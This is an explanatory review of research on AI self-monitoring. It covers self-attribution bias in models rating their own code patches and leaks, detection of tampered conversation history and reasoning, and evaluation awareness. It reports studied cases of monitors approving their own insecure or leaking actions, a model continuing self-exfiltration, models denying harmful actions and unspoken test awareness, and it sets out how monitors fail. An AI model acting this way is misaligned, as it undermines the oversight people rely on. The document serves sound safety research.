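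GPT-5's AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. GPT-5 therefore ranked about 1%, 8% and 11% of pairs wrongly, respectively.

Rating everything more generously would not have this effect, as these invented ratings show:

| Change from the fresh context | Passing patches | Failing patches | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7, 8, 9 | 2, 4, 6 | 1.00 |
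| Every rating rises by one point | 8, 9, 10 | 3, 5, 7 | 1.00 |
| One failing patch rises by four points | 7, 8, 9 | 2, 8, 6 | 0.83 |

The AUROC falls only if some failing patches catch up with passing ones in their ratings. GPT-5's ratings rose more for failing patches. Passing patches started with higher ratings, so they had less room to rise on a scale that ends at 10, which may explain part of the difference.

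In another test, the researchers planted comments in the code that looked like maintainers' notes and encouraged unsafe practices, such as database queries that an attacker could exploit. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed these comments, so every patch was insecure. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the format implied that the model had written it.

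The most extreme changes came from simulations in which a model handles a company's email, faces replacement and can leak confidential documents. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a real leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context but 0 when the format attributed the leak to the model. Such reversals were uncommon, but reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

An earlier version of the study, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025), gives averages for 65 risky computer actions, such as clicking a phishing link. After the researchers made a model take the action, the model's average risk rating fell from 82 to 61 out of 100 in the previous-turn format and by 15.6 points in the same-turn format. Neither format is consistently worse, since the same-turn format did more damage in the coding test.

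The averages for computer use may overstate the bias. Khullar and colleagues left out cases in which a model either denied taking a harmful action or substituted a safer one. A model that denies taking an action would probably also rate it as risky, so leaving these cases out could remove some of the harshest ratings.

### Being told "you wrote this"

Khullar and colleagues also kept insecure patches in the user's message and changed only the prompt's description of who wrote them. Changing the description typically moved a model's average rating by no more than about half a point on a ten-point scale. Risk ratings fell much further when the model judged a patch it had generated in the assistant turn.

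This result is similar in size to one in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, where labeling story elements as the judge's own raised scores by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. That is about 7% of the scale's range, while half a point is 5% of a ten-point range. The label had a smaller effect when the same judges rated research proposals. It raised the overall score by 0.20 on a scale from 1 to 10, and raised the score for novelty but lowered the one for feasibility.

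A label can also make a model harsher toward another model's work rather than more generous toward its own. GPT-5.5 gave story elements labeled as its own about the same scores as unlabeled ones, but gave lower scores to those labeled as another model's. Labels therefore have an effect, but a much smaller one than a model's own action in the assistant turn can have.

### Whose action it really was

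To find out whether the model has to have produced the action, Khullar and colleagues had each model rate patches by all the others. The bias was largest when judge and author were the same model, and often weak or absent when they differed. In the discussion under their summary on the forum LessWrong, *Self-Attribution Bias: When AI Monitors Go Easy on Themselves*, Khullar added that models showed little leniency toward their own patches in a fresh context. For code, the pattern is roughly this:

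| | Fresh context | Assistant's turn |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own patch | Little leniency | Strong leniency |
| Another model's patch | Little leniency | Weak or no leniency |

A patch's position and its real author each have little effect alone but a large effect together. The wording of the fresh-context prompt is therefore unlikely to explain the harsher ratings, because it would affect ratings of other models' patches just as much.

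The comparison is less convincing because, according to the paper's appendix, the judge in these tests was "told the output was generated by a different model". If the prompts included this statement, the weaker bias toward other models' patches could come partly from it rather than from the content of the patches.

The pattern is also less clear outside coding. In one set of computer-use scenarios, ratings shifted noticeably even though the rating models had produced none of the actions. With essays from another source, Khullar and colleagues report that favorable shifts were more common than unfavorable ones, but seven of the ten models became harsher on average. Both can be true if the unfavorable shifts were larger. The average change ranged from 0.74 points in the essay's favor for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points against it for Gemma 3 27B.

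### Recognition, commitment or leftover context

A model may judge whatever is in its own turn leniently unless the text seems to be someone else's. That would fit the computer-use results, because a click on a link has hardly any style that could reveal who chose it. Alternatively, a model might recognize its own writing and judge it more leniently for that reason, which would explain why the bias is strongest for its own patches. But it could recognize a patch just as well in a fresh context, where it shows little leniency.

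Models may also be biased toward staying consistent with what they have already done. The best evidence comes from *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had Gemma 3 12B choose between two possible latitudes for a city, gave it advice supposedly from another model, and let it answer again. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% of the time when it couldn't.

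Gemma wasn't just copying the visible answer. When the researchers replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one in an easy task about even numbers, it switched 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was visible. The bias also disappeared when they told Gemma that the visible answer to a latitude question came from another model. Gemma then changed it 33.2% of the time, about as often as when the answer was hidden (31.3%).

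Here a label made a large difference, unlike in Khullar and colleagues' test. Their labels described patches in a user's message, so the model had made no earlier choice. A label may remove a model's commitment to an earlier choice but be unable to create one. Researchers could test this by placing a patch in the assistant's turn and then telling the model that someone else wrote it.

Khullar and colleagues' multiple-choice tests also point to commitment. A model rated every option, chose one, and rated them all again. When the researchers inserted options as the answer, models favored the one they had chosen themselves. Being presented as the answer is therefore not enough to explain the higher rating, since that should have helped every option equally. The earlier version of the study included questions with no correct answer, and models became highly confident in their choices there too.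 An option's letter has no style to recognize, so these results fit commitment better than models recognizing their own prose.

Commitment alone doesn't explain the coding results, though. If a model treated everything in its turn as a commitment, it should also judge another model's patch leniently when the patch appears there. It probably treats an action as a commitment only when the action is close enough to what it would have done.

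A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested simpler causes. The judged text might appear in the context twice, or the conversation might still contain the process that led to it. Khullar and colleagues found the bias even after the reasoning a model wrote before acting had been removed, so that reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more or less room to reason also had no consistent effect. The bias sometimes weakened with longer reasoning, perhaps because an action that depended on deleted reasoning looks less like the model's own.

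Other parts of the conversation, including the original request and perhaps the planted comments in the security test, may contribute to the bias, but they probably aren't enough to cause it by themselves. They would also be there when the researchers insert another model's patch, and the bias is then much smaller.

### A direction for the speaker's role

Khullar and colleagues measured only ratings and approvals. They did not probe or edit activations, so their study can't show whether any internal representation of authorship causes the bias.

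Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, provides related internal evidence. The study gave 14 open-weight models the same wrong answer either in the user's message or at the start of the assistant's response, and measured how often they still reached the correct result. It defines the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the assistant's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

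The average blind spot was 64.5%. At that rate, a model that recovered from 80% of errors in a user's message would recover from about 28% of the same errors in its own turn.

Tsui then averaged the difference between activations in the two conditions at the last token of the error. Subtracting this direction at layer 13 made Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B correct more errors in their own turns, while random directions of the same length generally had little effect. Tsui calls it a conversational-role direction and doesn't claim that it represents authorship, since only the role header differed between the conditions. Adding the word "Wait" after an error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% but hardly moved the activations along this direction, so models can also start correcting themselves in another way.

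Tsui inserted the errors, so the text was off-policy, and position still had a large effect. Khullar and colleagues often found little effect in off-policy text. Tsui let models continue a response without asking them to check it, and many carried on or stopped, while Khullar and colleagues explicitly asked for a rating. This difference may explain the conflicting results. It may also explain why reasoning models had almost no blind spot in Tsui's tests, although reasoning did not reliably reduce self-attribution bias.

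Researchers could combine the two lines of work by editing the role information at the tokens of a patch, as Li and colleagues did with neutral descriptions, and then asking the model to rate the patch. If a patch in the assistant's turn then received the same rating it gets in a fresh context, the role representation would be a likely cause of the leniency.

### Testing and using self-monitors

Developers often test a monitor on a fixed set of examples that other models or people produced, but such a test can be misleading for self-monitoring. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in both assistant-turn formats, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 when GPT-5 rated them itself. This comparison changes the judge as well as whether the judge wrote the patches, but GPT-5 also reached 0.99 in a fresh context, so it could tell the patches apart. A developer relying on the fixed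 examples would expect about one wrongly ranked pair in 100 and could get around ten.

The developer might also set the wrong threshold for blocking an action. A uniform drop in risk ratings would let through more of the dangerous actions, even though it leaves the AUROC unchanged. Developers therefore need to test a self-monitor on actions it has just generated, in the format it will use after deployment.

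A monitor that approves its own harmful actions could also appear to be colluding with the agent it monitors. Khullar and colleagues consider deliberate collusion very unlikely in these models and warn that such approvals are not decisive evidence of a hidden plan.

They recommend moving the action and its transcript into a new context before asking for a judgment. Asking a follow-up question in the same conversation takes less computation, because the software can reuse stored results, but it brings back the format that produces the bias.

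The benefit of a fresh context is less certain in ordinary reviewing. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, documents and scripts by Claude Opus 4.6, then had the same model look for them. The model's F1 score was 28.6% when it reviewed in a fresh session, 27.1% for a single review in the original session, and 21.7% for a second review in the original session. The difference between the fresh session and the single same-session review was not statistically significant. Song had first reported a clear advantage over a single same-session review, but withdrew that conclusion after excluding a run with unverifiable records.

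Song planted the errors, so Claude had not made them while writing. Khullar and colleagues' results suggest that a fresh context should help most with mistakes the model made itself.

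## Frontier models that notice altered conversation history

Planting errors in a model's earlier work can give misleading results if the model detects the change. Wang and colleagues tested how often commercial models detect such changes. Their main subject, Claude Opus 4.5, identified 9% to 35% of inserted passages as not its own when asked about them, and up to 95% when the prompt gave it more help.

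### A test based on trivial preferences

A model might reject an inserted passage about stealing data on moral grounds, without noticing that it hadn't written the passage. Wang and colleagues therefore used questions with no moral content, such as whether the model prefers tea or coffee. GPT-5 wrote 3,000 questions, and 1,527 remained after the researchers removed duplicates. They worded each question seven ways and kept it for a given model only if the model made the same choice every time. Opus 4.5 was consistent on 652 questions. Eight models had enough stable preferences for the main test.

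The researchers inserted text in one of three places:

- *Reasoning*: the model receives the beginning of a line of reasoning that breaks off in mid-sentence, and continues it.
- *Start of the answer*: the model receives about 25 words of an answer and continues from there.
- *Earlier turn*: the conversation contains a complete invented answer, and the user then asks for a final choice.

The inserted text argued either for or against the model's usual choice. In the main test, the model under study wrote the inserts itself, in a separate conversation where the prompt specified which side to argue. The inserts were therefore off-policy, even though they came from the same model.

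Wang and colleagues measured *detection* and *resistance*. A model detects the insert if it answers "not me" when asked afterward whether all of its earlier text was its own. It resists the insert if its final choice differs from the one in the insert, whether or not it comments on the insert.

### Detection without resistance, and the reverse

Opus 4.5 disowned about a third of the inserts that argued against its preferences when they were in its reasoning or at the start of its answer, and 9% when they were in an earlier turn. It never disowned its unaltered text. Its balanced accuracy for altered reasoning was 67.6%, the average of about 35% on altered text and 100% on unaltered text.

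Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected alterations better than Opus. It disowned 89% of altered reasoning and 66% of altered openings, though it also disowned a few unaltered answers. Four of the eight models, including Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek V3, almost never disowned anything.

These rates depend heavily on the prompt. The default prompt required an immediate answer and mentioned that someone might have inserted text. Opus's accuracy fell for every kind of insert when the researchers didn't mention inserted text. It rose when they let Opus reason first, or when they described how such inserts work and what signs to look for. The 95% figure is for altered reasoning under the most effective prompt.

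Even that figure may not apply to the hidden reasoning of deployed models. Outsiders could not write into Claude's actual reasoning, so Wang and colleagues put a visible "thinking" tag in its answer and wrote the reasoning after it. When Opus detected altered reasoning, 97% of its explanations mentioned an odd structure, usually this tag. But the paper's examples of unaltered answers also contain the tag, and Opus didn't deny writing unaltered answers under the default prompt. The tag may have contributed to the detections, but it can't be the only thing that distinguished altered answers from unaltered ones.

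Detection and resistance often occurred separately. The table shows how often Opus did one without the other when the insert argued against its preference.

| Location of the insert | Disowned it but followed it | Claimed it but resisted it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

Across all models, locations and directions of argument, the correlation between detection accuracy and resistance was only 0.08, so a model that detects inserts well does not necessarily resist them well. Within a single model, the two can still be related. Opus disowned about 35% of altered reasoning and resisted about 49%. If these were independent, it would have done both in about 17% of cases, but it did both in about 24%, based on the published figures.

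Resistance is weak evidence that a model noticed anything. The researchers chose questions that the model always answered the same way, so a model that answered afresh would usually return to that choice. In about half of the cases where Opus resisted an earlier turn, it gave its usual answer without acknowledging the other one. In one case, it switched from the inserted answer, a lawn, to wildflowers, but still treated the inserted answer as its own, explaining that its "first answer" had followed convention.

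### Style affects detection, preference affects resistance

To separate the two causes, Wang and colleagues had other models reword the inserts without changing the argument. They then estimated how much the rewording and the direction of the argument changed the odds of each outcome. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect. If a model disowns 10% of inserts, an odds ratio of 4.7 would raise this to about 34%.

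| Model | Detection: reworded by another model | Detection: against its preference | Resistance: reworded by another model | Resistance: against its preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 16.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 13.5 |

In the Claude models, style affected detection more than a conflict with the model's preference did, but the conflict had by far the larger effect on resistance. Rewording did not affect Gemini 3 Flash's detection at all. In a second analysis that allowed for differences between questions, rewording had almost no effect on Opus's resistance, so the 1.6 in the table is probably too high.

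Another experiment supports this separation. The researchers added questions on which Opus had been less consistent. Opus resisted much more often on questions where its preference was stable, but it detected inserts about equally often on both kinds of question.

Some models that seemed unable to detect inserts could do so when the style was strange enough. Gemma 3 27B disowned 96% of inserts written in a cutesy internet style, 33% of those in pirate dialect, and 1% of those in capital letters. Opus disowned at least 88% of the inserts in each style. These figures do not show that the models recognized a different author, since a model could have written in pirate dialect itself if a user had asked. Wang and colleagues did not test whether models also disown their own text in such styles.

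### Long transcripts

Developers who test for misalignment sometimes place a model in the middle of a harmful task and check whether it continues. A model may continue because it believes it has already started the task. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 generally kept trying to copy itself out of its developer's control once it believed it had begun to do so.

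Wang and colleagues ran such a test with 500 synthetic transcripts of agents that sabotaged research, stole data or copied model weights. They cut each transcript shortly before another harmful step, let the model write the next message, and then asked whether it had generated the earlier ones. Opus 4.5 denied generating the earlier messages for 88% of the transcripts.

This test has no control, because the researchers had no examples of Opus behaving this badly on its own. A model that always denied responsibility for harmful actions would also score highly, and Khullar and colleagues saw models deny harmful actions in their experiments on self-attribution bias. The 88% result therefore shows that Opus rarely accepted these histories as its own, but not that it could tell an invented history from a real one.

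The researchers next used harmless transcripts, which let them compare a model's own work with that of other models. Six models fixed software bugs, carried out agent tasks and held ordinary chats. Each model then read transcripts from all six, placed in the assistant's turns, and judged whether it had written them. When the judge was a Claude model, the comparison left out transcripts by other Claude models. The table shows balanced accuracy for three versions of the question.

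| Judge and transcripts | No mention of inserted text | Basic question | Detailed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, coding | 53.7% | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, chat | 55.2% | 52.3% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 52.7% | 54.3% | 86.3% |
| GPT-5.2, coding | 42.2% | 41.0% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.2, chat | 53.5% | 74.0% | 72.9% |

Opus 4.5 did well on code and close to chance on chat, and GPT-5.2 did the reverse. A general ability to recognize one's own work should carry over from code to conversation, so the models probably relied on clues that were present in only some of the transcripts.

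Wang and colleagues identified two such clues. The first was whether the fix in a coding transcript had worked. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim they had written the transcript if it had. In one case, Gemini claimed a bug fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5, writing "I remember the whole thinking process." This resembles the link between "mine" and "best" that Davidson and colleagues suspected in 2024. Opus 4.6 had the opposite problem and denied writing nearly every coding transcript, including most of its own successful ones. It can't have done this with every version of the question, because a balanced accuracy of 86.3% requires it to claim at least 73% of its own work.

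The second clue was a fault in the testing software. When the software reloaded GPT-5.2's messages, it sometimes added a tag with an identification code. Opus 4.5 could see the tag and gave it as a reason for disowning a message. The transcript viewer did not show the tag, so a correct answer based on it would have looked like self-recognition to anyone who read only the transcript. On chat transcripts, the paper's reported rate for Opus, apparently the share it disowned, was 34% with the tags and 10% without them. On coding transcripts, the rate was slightly lower with the tags, though there were only 47 of these.

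### The same conversations for every model

These comparisons depend on what each model happened to write. In a third set of tests, Wang and colleagues gave 14 models the same 198 conversations from two public datasets. In most versions, they replaced one assistant turn with text from one of six models. The model under test then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely this turn was to have come from a different source than the other assistant turns.

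Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 scored 0.76 and 0.75, GPT-5.2 scored 0.66, and GPT-4.1 mini only 0.34. A score below 0.5 means GPT-4.1 mini tended to score the original turns as more suspicious than the replacements.

This test is well controlled, but the original turns came from the public datasets, so it doesn't measure whether a model recognizes its own text. A model had to find the turn that didn't match the rest, much as Zhu and colleagues' models had to find a foreign edit in a story. In one conversation, the assistant discussed crime near an address casually, but the replaced turn gave a formal list of resources. Claude Sonnet 4 rated that turn 85 and mentioned the change in style.

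The results also provide a rough check for self-recognition, because all six models that wrote replacements were among the 14 judges. If a judge could recognize its own writing, it should have rated its own replacements differently from the others. The ratings were roughly the same whichever model had written the replacement.

A model could also suspect a turn without identifying which sentences were foreign. Opus 4.6 had an F1 score of only 0.12 at identifying them, while GPT-4o-mini, which was below chance at detection, scored 0.55. These scores are hard to compare because the foreign text usually filled the entire turn, so a model that marked every sentence would score well without any skill. In the crime example, Sonnet 4 marked one of the 13 foreign sentences.

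When the researchers asked models only to continue the conversation, fewer than 1% of any model's replies mentioned tampering, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 mentioned it at all. *Prefill awareness*, an earlier post by Africa, Souly and colleagues, likewise described models' ability to notice tampering as shallow, inconsistent across models and rarely spontaneous.

### Altered reasoning in open models

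Results for open-weight reasoning models are more negative. Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Current LLMs seem to rarely detect CoT tampering*, edited the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on math problems. The models rarely flagged the edits, though they were more likely to notice one that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision, according to a summary by Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*

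Napa and colleagues extended this work to four models, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, and to questions from science, the humanities and competition mathematics. They altered half of the reasoning traces and asked the models whether anyone had changed them. The models did no better than chance unless they were warned that this might have happened. A warning usually helped only slightly, even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the reasoning or replaced all of it with another model's.

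The replacement test is the most relevant to authorship, because a model that knew its own way of reasoning should have noticed that all the reasoning came from another model. Napa and colleagues also gave models another model's reasoning from the start and altered half of the traces. The models detected these changes about as well as changes to their own reasoning, with no significant differences. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models notice anomalies in general and have no special knowledge of their own reasoning.

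Detection also depended on the kind of edit. When told that someone had changed one step, the models found an inserted irrelevant step, which stands out to any reader, 42.5% to 89.5% of the time. They found a paraphrased or deleted step less than 10% of the time.

These findings are consistent with the results for Claude. The open-weight models in Wang and colleagues' main test also had detection rates near zero, and reasoning about a math problem contains fewer signs of personal preference than an answer about wildflowers. Napa and colleagues could not test leading commercial models because developers generally do not let outsiders write into those models' hidden reasoning.

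### What a monitor could read

Developers would use a monitor to find out whether the model has noticed inserted text, since their software already records which text they inserted. The monitor could therefore raise a false alarm on text the model generated itself, or on inserted text that the model has not identified as foreign. The second kind of false alarm is harder to measure because nobody has an independent record of what a model has noticed.

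| Signal | Example of a false alarm | Test as a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Stated answer | The model disowns its own failed code | Tested on altered and unaltered text |
| Output entropy | Entropy is high because the model wrote something unusual | Researchers compared averages, not alarms for single conversations |
| Role probe | The probe assigns a user-style letter drafted by the model to the user | Tested on tool output mistaken for a user's message, not on altered assistant text |
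| Self-authorship vector | The vector is weak on the model's own dry or hostile prose | Proposed as a warning sign, but not tested as one |

Stated answers are the best supported by evidence, but their false alarm rate varies with the task. On the preference questions, it was 0% for Opus 4.5, up to 4.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and up to 7.9% for Gemini 3 Flash. Even at a low rate, false alarms can outnumber correct ones if altered conversations are rare. If 100 of 10,000 conversations had an altered opening, a monitor with Sonnet 4.5's rates for altered openings (66% detection and 2.6% false alarms) would raise 66 correct alarms and about 257 false ones.

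Asking the question also changes what it measures. For Opus 4.5, a warning about inserted text at the start of the conversation raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points, so an answer given after such a warning overstates what the model would have noticed without it. Developers could leave the original conversation unaffected by asking the question in a copy after it ends. The model may still answer incorrectly, as the ten open-weight models that Nguyen and colleagues tested often did. PulseAugur's *LLMs fail to reliably self-report adversarial prefill attacks, study finds* reports that three kinds of fine-tuning widened the gap between the models' answers about prefilled text and about their own, but also made most of the models easier to manipulate with prefills.

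Entropy would probably respond to foreign text more often than models' stated answers do, but it measures how predictable a text is, not who wrote it. In Cetoli's test with substituted words, an entropy monitor would have flagged text that the models had not identified as foreign.

The role probes by Edelman and colleagues come closest to a working monitor, but they detect text that a model has assigned to the wrong role. An inserted assistant message has the assistant's tag and usually the assistant's style, so a role probe would probably classify it as an ordinary assistant message. It would therefore miss most of the changes that Wang and colleagues made.

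The self-authorship vector is the only one of the three internal signals that researchers built from text a model had written. However, it predicted Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answer well only just before the model gave it, and by then a developer could read the answer itself. Ackerman and Panickssery also had the model judge finished texts, so their study doesn't show how the vector responds to a changed message in the middle of a conversation.

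Wang and colleagues measured only behavior and call for research on the mechanism. A useful next step would be to record all three internal signals on altered and unaltered transcripts from the same model, then check which signal predicts that the model will later deny writing the text. The unaltered transcripts should include failed work and unusual styles, because those are likely to cause false alarms.

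### "This is not mine" and "this is a test"

A model can notice foreign text in its history without learning that it is in a test, because developers also insert assistant messages in ordinary products. They may do this to show the model the format they want, or to continue a conversation that started with another model. Many tests contain no altered text, and a monitor for authorship would miss a model that had recognized such a test from an implausible scenario.

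Wang and colleagues repeated the preference test with 331 questions about ethics and AI safety, some of which asked whether the model would agree with statements about seeking power. Opus 4.5 was more resistant to altered reasoning on these questions (86.8%, up from 48.7%) but worse at detecting it (balanced accuracy of 52.7%, down from 67.2%). It sometimes remarked that the question looked like a test of power-seeking, but in its replies it essentially never disowned the inserted text. More often it treated the text as its own mistake, for instance by saying that it had been overthinking.

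On the harmful transcripts, GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misbehavior in about 94% of cases, compared with about 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Wang and colleagues say newer models may do better because they are more inclined to return to good behavior, or because they are better at recognizing bad behavior, noticing inserted text, or recognizing an evaluation. The test is meant to measure only the first. Noticing inserted text or recognizing an evaluation could make a model look safer than it would be in real use, and each would need to be measured separately.

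Developers already measure evaluation awareness in newer models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, states that the model mentions being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models did. Its internal representations also appear to largely distinguish evaluations from real use, though the effects on its behavior have so far been modest. The card also reports that Sonnet 5 is slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6. Susceptibility reflects how well a model resists inserted text more than whether it detects it, so this result doesn't show whether Sonnet 5 is worse at noticing such text.

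Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives a more detailed measurement. According to the summary in *Evaluation Awareness*, researchers examined the model's activations and found signs that it was considering whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioral tests. A breakdown by turn compares this internal signal with what the model wrote:

| Signs of evaluation awareness | Share of turns |
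|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signal | 9.4% |
| Internal signal only | 6.5% |
| Mentioned in the text only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

The internal signal was clearly present in 6.8% of turns, and the model mentioned being tested in only about one in 23 of those. A monitor that relied on the model's words would therefore have missed most of the turns that the internal measure flagged. The model mentioned a test in 1.1% of turns, and the clear internal signal was absent from almost three-quarters of those. Either the measure misses some awareness, or a model can write about being tested without the internal state that the measure is meant to detect.

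An experiment could test whether this signal is related to authorship. Researchers would alter half of the transcripts in both realistic conversations and obvious tests, then measure whether the model denies writing the text and whether it suspects a test. If suspicion rose mainly in the realistic conversations where the model had noticed an alteration, that would be evidence that recognizing text it didn't write leads the model to conclude that it is being tested. If suspicion depended only on the scenario, developers would need one monitor for whether the model notices alterations and another for whether it suspects a test.
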